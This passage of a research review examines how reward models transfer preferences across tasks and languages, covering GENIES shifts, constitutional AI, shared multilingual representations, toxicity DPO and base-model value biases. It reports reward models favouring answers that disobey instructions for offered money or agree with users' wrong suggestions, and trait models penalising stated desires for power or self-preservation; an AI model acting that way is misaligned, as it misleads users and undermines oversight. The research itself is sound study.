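If helpfulness transfers fairly well (p = 0.75) but the two qualities agree in only a fifth of the pairs (q = 0.2), the accuracy is 0.15 + 0.20, or 35%. Better transfer lowers the accuracy further, to 26% when p is 0.9. If q is 0.5, the accuracy is 50% for every value of p. A reward model can therefore score at chance on a new standard even when the old one has transferred perfectly, if the two standards are unrelated.

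Below-chance accuracy doesn't show that the model transferred a standard of helpfulness. Refusals tend to be short, so a model that had learned only to favour longer replies would also tend to prefer harmful ones. Either way, the same base model ended up with opposite preferences depending on which labels it was trained on, so pretraining can't have given it a single notion of a good reply that any reasonable labels would select.

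Mixing the two datasets solved most of the problem, and more completely for larger models. Bai and colleagues varied the proportions in steps of ten percentage points while keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons, and the accuracy of larger models depended less on the mixture. They also weighted the two losses as

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

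Their explanation is that a reward model trained on both datasets may in effect classify the request first, then score the reply by the matching standard. The score is the dot product of the representation at the end of the reply with a single vector, so that representation has to differ between refusals of dangerous requests and refusals of innocent ones. If a small model represents the two refusals almost identically, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other, and training can only reach a compromise between the two standards.

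Another of their experiments supports this. They measured how far a prompt's activations lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts, and used that distance to detect harmful prompts without using any harmful examples. For the 52-billion-parameter model, a random harmful prompt lay further away than a random helpful one about 85% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models separated the two kinds of prompt less clearly.

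Most pairs of standards probably conflict much less. When Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on a mix of their dialogue data and Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, the models did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

### Which standard did the labels teach?

Bai and colleagues chose two standards that they knew to conflict. More often, a single dataset is compatible with several standards, because the preferred answers are more correct, more agreeable and more like ordinary writing than the rejected ones. A test on similar data can't show which standard the reward model has learned. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduced 69 distribution shifts, in eight categories, to test this. Each shift pairs a source dataset with a target dataset, and in both the reward model has to pick the answer that follows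 the instruction better.

| Category | Example of a source and a target |
|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming → US history |
| Answer quality | Choosing between two poor answers → choosing between two better ones |
| Difficulty | Easy visual puzzles → hard ones |
| Similarity to pretraining text | Normal Python → Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | Ordinary instructions → instructions that call for Spanish answers |
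| Context | Mathematics questions → writing mathematics exam questions |
| Unwanted personas | Ordinary instructions → instructions that offer money for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | Pairs where the shorter answer is better → pairs where the longer one is |

Clymer and colleagues call the first six categories "extreme" because the material changes a lot. They designed the last two to probe for particular mistakes, using pairs in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually accompanies it.

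They compared each reward model with one tuned on the target itself, using a measure called elicitation:

elicitation = accuracy after tuning on the source / accuracy after tuning on the target

A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned only on Python programming, picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions. Its elicitation, meaning its accuracy divided by that of a model tuned on history, was 87%, which implies that the history-tuned model would have reached about 97%. Elicitation was 96% for transfer from normal to altered Python, and 75% from easy to hard visual puzzles. After training on general instructions and knowledge questions, the model preferred answers that disobeyed an instruction if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Reward models also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and they preferred answers that repeated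 common human misconceptions.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the good results on extreme shifts did not come from learning to judge whether an answer follows instructions. They compared the reward model with a rule that needs no fine-tuning and picks the answer to which the base model assigns higher probability (lower perplexity). Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy correlated with the rule's at 0.7. The reward model and the rule also tended to fail on the same examples. On average, the reward model chose the same answer as the rule on 70% of target pairs but the correct answer on only 66%.

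There is only weak evidence that the reward models learned the rule from the labels as a surface cue, much as they might learn to use length. They could have done so, since the rule picked the preferred answer in 78% of source pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones, perhaps because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few to get it right. But in that case they should have copied the rule's mistakes most closely where it had worked best on the source data, and Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind (a correlation of 0.2).

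A reward model also has no initial preference for probable text, because its output layer starts from random values. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels would reverse its preferences. Differences in ability don't explain the pattern either. Models tuned on each target were nearly perfect in most cases, and their accuracy was almost unrelated to how well transfer worked.

Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning most easily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona. On this account, the labels determine whether the reward model favours or penalises a feature, while the base model strongly influences which feature that is. They describe their evidence as weak, but the suggestion is an important variant of the idea that labels select something the base model already represents. The labels may select the kind of answer an agreeable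 person on the internet would write, which is also a good answer unless the instruction asks for something unusual.

Reward models must learn more than a preference for probable text. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries written by policies trained on human feedback. The more probable summary was the better one in at most half of these pairs, yet their reward models agreed with people on 62% of them. These models were trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons from the same task, so the labels may have had more influence than in GENIES. Newer reward models still show some preference for probable text. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, they mostly gave lower scores to the less probable chat answers within a given language.

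Larger LLaMA models transferred better than smaller ones across the extreme shifts but not, on average, across the probing ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the probability rule. The tested models were all within a factor of ten in size and had no instruction tuning. A reward model that starts from an instruction-tuned model may behave differently, because that model has already been trained to follow unusual instructions.

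Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark, including the one with Spanish answers, and compared ways of fine-tuning. They scored each method by its improvement over the probability rule, divided by the accuracy of a model tuned on the target. A perfect method would score about 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the reward model (with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights) scored 4%. The best method, mass mean shift, scored 12%. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and rates each answer along the direction that separates the average activations of good and bad answers. On data like the training data, it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (86% against 94%).

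Mass mean shift fitted the source labels less closely but transferred better, as one would expect if the base model already has useful representations and fine-tuning partly overrides them. The advantage is small, though, and mass mean shift was still near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

### From five traits to general harmlessness

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) first trained a reward model at Anthropic on a deliberately narrow standard. It penalised five traits in a chatbot's answers: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. A language model with 175 billion parameters, instead of people, labelled the answers by comparing pairs of replies according to a written principle, chosen at random from four for each trait.

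The resulting 175-billion-parameter trait model was better at penalising the five traits than reward models trained on human judgements of helpfulness, or of helpfulness and harmlessness together. It also did reasonably well on traits not covered by its labels, such as narcissism and psychopathy. Trait models with up to 52 billion parameters did much worse on most traits.

Kundu and colleagues then tested the trait model on two broader sets of comparisons. One has 500 pairs in which four crowdworkers agreed about which reply was less harmful, and the other has 438 pairs covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trait model did better on the first set than the reward model trained only on helpfulness, but much worse on the second than the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This partial transfer is plausible, since an answer that shows no desire for power may still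 be unhelpful or false.

Trait models also became less accurate on the 500 harmlessness pairs as they grew larger and recognised the traits better. This may be because larger models fit the narrow standard more exactly, while smaller ones learn only a rough standard of unpleasantness that is closer to what the crowdworkers judged.

In the most informative comparison, Kundu and colleagues kept the same questions and pairs of replies and changed only the principles. They replaced the principles about particular traits with variously worded questions about which reply was better for humanity. The model trained on these labels did better than the trait model on both broad tests and was nearly as good on some of the traits. It had more trouble with insistence on an identity, preferring the harmless answer almost 60% of the time. A third model, trained with the same principles on a wider range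 of questions, was even better at detecting harm.

The first two cases used the same base model and texts, so the difference in transfer must come from the labels. But a pretrained language model produced those labels, and it had to interpret a standard like "good for humanity" for itself. The broader transfer may therefore reflect a broad concept of harm that the labelling model learned in pretraining and passed on through its judgements.

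## Measurements of the representations that languages share

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred what a base model represents from the answers that its reward model prefers. Researchers can also examine a model's activations directly. If a multilingual model represents an English answer and its Korean translation in much the same way, a score learned from English labels could transfer to Korean.

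### Translations inside a model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the last-token representations of each sentence and its translation, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated sentences can also have similar vectors, so they subtracted the average similarity between sentences that did not match. Translations were more similar than non-matching sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for two mostly English Llama models, the mostly Chinese Baichuan 2, and BLOOM, whose pretraining text has no dominant language.

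They also applied each model's output layer to its intermediate layers, to see which next word each layer came closest to predicting. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its layers from about 17 to 31 (of 32) gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. Baichuan 2's middle layers tended to be closer to Chinese words, even on English text. The shared representation seems to be closer to whichever language dominated pretraining. That may be one reason why English labels transfer well, but these measurements involved no reward models.

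A model might represent translations similarly without using the similarity. To test this, Wu, Yu and colleagues subtracted Llama 3's activations for the word "Bad" from those for "Good", then added or subtracted the difference while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The English words shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents did, with little loss of fluency.

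Some of the sharing extends beyond human languages. The models' representation of "5+3" was close to that of "five plus three", and closer to "two plus six" than to sums with a different value. After a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the English word "and" before the last layers predicted the next piece of code. This sharing may help explain the transfer from mathematics labels to programming, but the evidence is weak because the code tests had no matched pairs of equivalent texts.

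Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether sharing depends on English. They trained small 12-layer models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model on the other four languages alone. They then trained a second network to re-express each model's computations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For each feature they counted the text sequences in each language that activated it, and converted the counts to shares p. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy

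H = −Σ p log p

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active only in Arabic scores 0, one that is equally common in all five languages scores 1, and one that is equally common in English and French but absent elsewhere scores 0.43.

The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This happened with every mixture, including the one without English, but not in four-layer models trained on simple stories, so this kind of sharing may need a minimum depth.

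Larger models also seem to share more of their representations across languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The researchers also compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Haiku shared more than twice the proportion that a smaller model did. Larger base models may not make reward models transfer better, however, since Hong and colleagues' English-trained Qwen models were about as accurate in other languages with 3 billion parameters as with 7 billion.

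### Directions for human values

Sentiment and antonyms are a long way from answer quality. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied seven concepts that are closer to it, including truthfulness, fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages and three model families. For each concept and language they took N pairs of texts, one on each side of the concept, and averaged the differences between their last-token representations:

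v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

A new pair counted as correct if v · h⁺ was greater than v · h⁻. A reward model's pairwise accuracy is calculated the same way, but here v replaces the trained vector w and the base model is unchanged. The method is also nearly the same as mass mean shift, which transferred best in Clymer and colleagues' benchmark.

Even the smallest model was right on at least 65% of pairs in every language in its pretraining data, and the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% in ten of twelve languages. Vectors from a model's dominant language mostly worked in other languages at least as well as those languages' own vectors, but vectors from other languages less often did as well in the dominant language as its own. Transfer was more even in both directions in BLOOMZ, whose pretraining data was more balanced, except for languages such as Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of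 that data.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the English vectors were rather unlike those of the other languages but still transferred well. A vector ranks a pair correctly whenever its dot product with h⁺ − h⁻ is positive, and vectors at quite different angles can meet that condition. Cosine similarity between two languages' vectors is therefore an imperfect guide to transfer.

These accuracies are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each case. The texts are also machine translations of English datasets, and some pairs are easy to separate by topic. One harmfulness pair consists of a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and a request for one on making a bomb, which a vector could tell apart by detecting weapons.

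A model can represent a value along the same direction in several languages and still behave differently in each. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 14,400 dilemmas around twelve Chinese social values, such as integrity and the rule of law, and translated them into five other languages. Vectors they derived from the Chinese texts also pushed models towards those values in the other five. Without the vectors, though, a model's preferences depended on the language of the question. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the score for agreement with the value-aligned choice averaged 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian.

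### From a shared direction to a score

A simple model shows how a shared representation would produce transfer. Suppose the representation of an answer is the sum of two parts:

h = q + l

Here q depends on the answer's content and is the same in every language, while l depends only on the language. The reward model's score is then

r = w · h = w · q + w · l

Two Korean answers have the same l, so the difference between their scores is w · (q₁ − q₂), the same as for their English versions. Any w that ranks English answers correctly therefore also ranks their Korean translations correctly. No choice of w can produce the earlier scoring function r′, which agrees with r in English and reverses it in Korean.

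The term w · l cancels when two English answers are compared, as it does for two Korean answers, so English labels don't constrain it. It shifts all of a language's scores by a fixed amount, much like the offsets that Zhou and colleagues found in models that still ranked most answers correctly.

Real models fit this account only roughly. Languages share representations most in the middle layers, but a reward model computes its score from the last layer, where ordinary language models are more language-specific. The argument also holds when q is unrelated to quality, so a learned preference for long answers would transfer just as well.

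### How far reward training moves the representations

Hong and colleagues measured how their reward models' final representations differed from those of the base models. They used Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset with parallel texts in many languages, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the same passage through the model in English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese.
2. Keep the last hidden state for each language, and stack the five vectors as the rows of a matrix.
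3. Compute the matrix's five singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how far the rows extend along each of five perpendicular directions.
4. Divide the largest by the total, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₅).

The result is 1 if the five vectors are parallel. If they are equally long, it is 0.2 when they are perpendicular, 0.38 when every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, 0.63 when the similarity is 0.9, and 0.85 when it is 0.99.

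The English-trained reward models stayed closest to their base models. The Korean-trained ones moved furthest, towards a higher share, which means the five languages' vectors became more alike. Both effects were stronger for Llama than for Qwen, and Llama's same-language reward models also trailed its English-trained one by more. Hong and colleagues conclude that a reward model should preserve its base model's representations and that training on English does this best.

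Wu, Yu and colleagues treat similar vectors for translations as a sign of a useful shared representation, while Hong and colleagues treat them as damage. Both could be right, depending on what happens to unrelated passages. If Korean training pushes all text towards one direction regardless of meaning, the model loses distinctions that it needs, but if only translations converge, transfer should improve. The singular-value measure can't separate these cases, because all five rows are versions of the same passage. Repeating it with five different passages would give a baseline that separates them.

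Some collapse is also expected in any reward model, since its last representation only has to support one number. The larger movement after Korean training may also come from noise in the machine-translated text. The match between representation change and accuracy is suggestive at best, because it rests on two base models and five training languages.

The argument also needs the base model's representations to be worth preserving, and for this Hong and colleagues turned to token embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, the raw score of token i as the next token is

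‖h‖ · ‖eᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ

where eᵢ is the token's embedding and θᵢ its angle to the representation h. Earlier research had linked the lengths ‖eᵢ‖ to imbalances in pretraining text. Hong and colleagues sorted tokens by language and compared the distributions of lengths. In two models pretrained mainly on English, OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, English tokens had a different distribution from the other languages' tokens, especially Korean and Chinese ones. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the distributions were similar across all five languages.

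This is reasonable evidence that Qwen and Llama learned from a substantial amount of text in each language, but it is indirect evidence about reward models. An embedding's length describes one token outside any context, and it doesn't indicate whether an English sentence and its Korean translation have similar representations. A model that processed the two languages with entirely separate features could have identical length distributions for both. The comparison also doesn't relate embedding lengths to the accuracy of any reward model.

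### Toxic text in seventeen languages

The most detailed account of a mechanism behind cross-lingual preference transfer comes from a study of policies, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024). Li, Yong and Bach used DPO to train several multilingual models to prefer a non-toxic continuation over a toxic one for each of 24,576 English prompts. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that tend to elicit toxic text. The table shows the estimated probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, averaged over the languages.

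| Model | Before | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of those models' parameters to save memory. Every model became somewhat less fluent.

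To find out why the training transferred, they looked at the neurons of mGPT. In each layer, a neuron has a key vector k, which determines what activates it, and a value vector u, which it adds to the representation in proportion to its activation:

layer output = Σ σ(kⱼ · x) uⱼ

Here x is the incoming representation and σ is an activation function, not the σ in the Bradley–Terry model. A value vector makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

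Li and colleagues trained a classifier on English comments to find the direction that separates toxic from harmless text, then picked the 100 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it. Of the 196,608 neurons in mGPT, 36 of these 100 were active when the model continued the English prompts. Although the search had used only English, the value vectors promoted words on the same theme in many languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated the neurons. Manually lowering the 36 activations cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After English DPO, the same neurons were less active in every language.

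English training seems to have reduced the activity of neurons that the other languages also use. The intervention shows that these neurons contribute to toxic output in all 17 languages. It does not show that DPO works only through them, because the training also changed the rest of the model.

If this account is right, transfer should be better for languages that mGPT represents more like English. Li and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts with parallel translations, measuring how often the representation of a non-English prompt could be used to identify its English counterpart. Across languages, this retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half the variation in that fall. Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls in toxicity, but they also had the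 least pretraining text, so the effect of similarity to English is hard to separate from that of mGPT's general competence in the language.

The study measured what policies write and did not use a reward model to score text. Its results are still relevant to reward models because a DPO-trained policy has an implicit reward, which is lower for text that training made less probable. But avoiding toxic words is a much narrower standard than judging which of two explanations is better. Even within safety, transfer depends on the task. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to Chinese.

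### Features inside reward models

Direct evidence would have to come from reward models themselves. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 English answer pairs from RewardBench. The last representation, h, is the sum of contributions from the token embedding and from each layer's attention block and block of neurons, so a score of the form w · h splits exactly into one term for each contribution.

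By this measure, the last few layers contribute most to the gap between the scores of better and worse answers. In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers, well past the middle layers, where languages share the most of their representations. Earlier layers may still represent quality, but in a direction that w doesn't pick up.

Nadaf then tested which components the score depends on by replacing each component's activations for the better answer with those for the worse one. The effects of these replacements did not match the components' contributions to the score. On one helpfulness pair, the last block of neurons contributed most to the Skywork score (5.6 points), but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing the first block changed the score by 30.3 points. Over all 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution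 and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These figures are rough because they come from a single pair for each of three categories, but they are a good reason not to treat a feature's contribution to a score as proof that the score depends on it.

Nadaf also derived directions for six concepts from contrasting texts and computed their cosine similarity with w, which bears on whether the score tracks quality. In the Skywork model, agreement (0.34) and verbosity (0.32) were slightly closer to w than helpfulness was (0.29). Adding each direction to the representation raised the score linearly, with slopes from 0.71 to 1.00. But each slope was 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine similarity, as geometry predicts if the direction is added just before the score is computed, so this test adds little to the similarities. In ArmoRM, no concept's similarity exceeded 0.08.

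Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *SAFER* (2025) compares a reward model's activations on the preferred and rejected answers to safety questions to find safety-related features. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features that respond to formatting by giving the reward model the same content in different styles, and suppresses them without retraining the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the features into the reward model itself.

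No published study seems to have measured the representations that one reward model shares across several languages. Such a study could identify the features that separate good from bad English answers, check whether the same features separate Korean answers, and then suppress them to see whether accuracy falls in both languages. The last step matters because a feature can appear in both languages without having the same effect in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 features in each of two Gemma language models that appeared in all four of its translation settings, which combined English, Chinese and Japanese. It then had to test separately whether the features caused the models to translate.

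*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measured how features of written reasoning relate to whether the final answer is correct, separately for each model and language. The strength of the relationship varied between languages, and for some features its direction reversed. The features came from the text, not from a reward model's activations, but a reward model that had learned such a feature from English labels would apply it with the wrong sign in some languages.

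## Same labels, different pretrained representations

Researchers can test how much of a reward model's behaviour comes from the base model and how much from the labels by keeping the labels fixed and changing the base model or its representations. This is a more direct test than measuring activations, which can show that languages share representations but can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the labels.

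### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on different base models. Their method, exhaustive token search, takes a prompt that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and ranks every token in the reward model's vocabulary by its score as the answer. When they first used the method, a Gemma reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama reward model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

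They measured such differences with a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "friendship"). They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 prompts, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

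When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't giving certain words high scores regardless of the question. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, a Llama model's ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), while a Gemma model's included 5 communion words and no agency words.

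The results with a second dictionary, of moral terms, are harder to interpret. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they may have little to do with what the models score as good.

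Public reward models also differ in size, training data and training method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the base models, comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) assign to agency and communion words as answers. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the same pattern as the reward models.

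They also used the idea behind DPO, that the log of the ratio between two policies' probabilities acts as a reward. Here the two policies are Gemma and Llama, as if someone had produced Llama by preference training on Gemma. The plain ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

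where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. Suppose "Freedom" has p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. The log ratio is 2.3 and the score is 0.63. A stray symbol with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁸ has a much larger log ratio, 9.2, but its score is practically zero. Christian and colleagues compared every pairing of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly grew with the size of either model.

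### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, starting from the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and using the same labels, loss and settings for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on each saved version.

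With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved version. It narrowed over the next few thousand steps but did not close, and it stabilised about a third of the way through training. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

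The amount of data mattered more than its source. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. This threshold is approximate because only their largest run, with 106,000 pairs, was that big. It also didn't hold for a third base model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The reward model built on it ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma one did. With the Skywork data, its gap with the others did not narrow during training, even after 106,000 pairs, and may have widened.

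The Llama and Gemma versions of the Generalizable Reward Models, a set of public models, differed strikingly on agency and communion even though both were trained on 632,000 pairs and then on the Skywork data. This was the largest gap relative to the amount of data. However, the developers kept the base model's output layer for predicting words and added a penalty that preserves its ability to write text. That penalty may also preserve the base model's biases, so these models don't show that 632,000 pairs would be too few to remove those biases in ordinary training.

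Preference data mostly compares full answers to ordinary requests, and few of those comparisons depend on whether love is better than freedom. The experiments therefore show the base model's influence on a question that the labels barely cover. Cross-lingual transfer is similar, because English labels don't determine the Korean scores. When the labels do cover a question, they can completely override the base model's influence, as when Bai and colleagues trained reward models with opposite preferences from the same starting point.

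One-word answers are also very different from the paragraphs that reward models usually score. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens or more and found similar patterns, which is somewhat reassuring. They did not test whether a policy trained against the Llama reward model would write more about freedom.

### Biases that follow the base model, and biases that don't

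*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which share a training pipeline but start from different base models. It also tests a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that starts from the same base model as one of the Skywork models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This allows a rough comparison of how much the base model and the rest of the training matter.

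One test used only factual questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. The user's message suggested an answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave that answer its highest score. In another test, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer, then computed the rank correlation between the level that scored highest and whether the model had picked the right answer. A well-calibrated reward model would have a high correlation.

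| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.07 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.27 |

For agreement with wrong suggestions, the training seems to matter more than the base model. The two Llama-based models differ by about 27 points, but the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by only 7. For confidence, the base model seems to matter more. The two Llama-based models score 0.35 and 0.27, while the Llama and Qwen models from the same pipeline score 0.35 and 0.18. This is only suggestive, because there are four models and the first test used a different set of questions for each. But it fits the idea that some qualities depend on the labels and others on the base model.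 Plenty of preference data probably includes answers that wrongly agree with the user, and much less of it includes stated confidence levels.

### Keeping the representations close to the base model

If the base model's representations are useful for judging answers in general, fine-tuning on one dataset may damage them. Hong and colleagues suggested this for transfer between languages. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on transfer between English preference datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using ANCHOR, a method that penalises representation drift.

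Le and colleagues worked in a weak-to-strong setting, which imitates a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small teacher model learns from true labels on half of the training data, then labels the other half. A larger student model learns only from the teacher's labels. They used one pair of Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and one pair of Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion.

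For each pair of answers, the teacher gives a probability q that the first is better, and the student gives its own probability p, computed from its scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The training loss is

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] + λ (D₁ + D₂)

The first part is smallest when p equals q. The second part is the anchor. D₁ and D₂ measure how far the student's representations of the two answers have moved from those of a frozen copy of the same model:

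D = (1 / (T·d)) Σ ‖h_student − h_frozen‖²

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the answer, and d is the length of each vector. By default the anchor applies to the last layer, from which the reward model computes its score. The frozen copy is needed only in training, where it adds about 14% to the running time.

Three of the six datasets compare answers for helpfulness (Anthropic's helpfulness data, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three for harmlessness (Anthropic's harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Le and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on the other two in its group, which gives 24 transfers across the two model families. The data varies a lot even within a group. The average preferred answer is 389 tokens long in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers, while people compared the answers in the other two helpfulness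 datasets.

The table shows accuracy on five of the transfers. The last two columns are for 8-billion-parameter models trained on true labels from either the source or the target dataset.

| Trained on → tested on | Teacher | Student, no anchor | Student, ANCHOR | True source labels | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic helpful (Llama) | 62.1 | 62.7 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 72.6 |
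| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic helpful (Llama) | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 72.6 |
| Anthropic helpful → HelpSteer3 (Llama) | 64.3 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 79.3 |
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic helpful (Qwen) | 59.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 71.3 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF (Qwen) | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 88.1 |

In the first row, the anchor raised the student's margin over its teacher from 0.60 points to 4.41. In the third and fourth rows it made transfer worse, and in the fourth it left the student 2.6 points below its much smaller teacher. Changing the anchor's strength or layer did not fix that case. Overall, ANCHOR beat ordinary training in about three-quarters of the 24 transfers, and by 0.9 points on average.

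Most of the loss from changing datasets remained. Students trained with ANCHOR scored on average 5.45 points below models trained on true labels in the target dataset. Le and colleagues attribute only 0.23 points of this gap to replacing true source labels with the teacher's labels. The other 5.22 points separate models trained on true source labels from models trained on true target labels, so they would remain even if the source labels were perfect.

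The average also combines two very different gaps with true labels, 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness (calculated from the accuracies in the paper). One reason for the small harmlessness gap is that models trained on RAIL or on Anthropic's data were 3 to 7 points more accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. RAIL has fewer than a third as many training examples as PKU-SafeRLHF, so its advantage can't come from having more labels. Cleaner labels are a possible explanation. In all three harmlessness datasets, the preferred answer also tends to be the shorter one, so some of this transfer may come from that surface cue.

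Preserving representations does less to close the helpfulness gap if the datasets were labelled to different standards. An annotator comparing two short chat replies may judge helpfulness differently from one grading long technical answers. Le and colleagues say that prompts, answer styles and labelling rules change together in their tests, so they can't establish that drift is the only cause of the losses.

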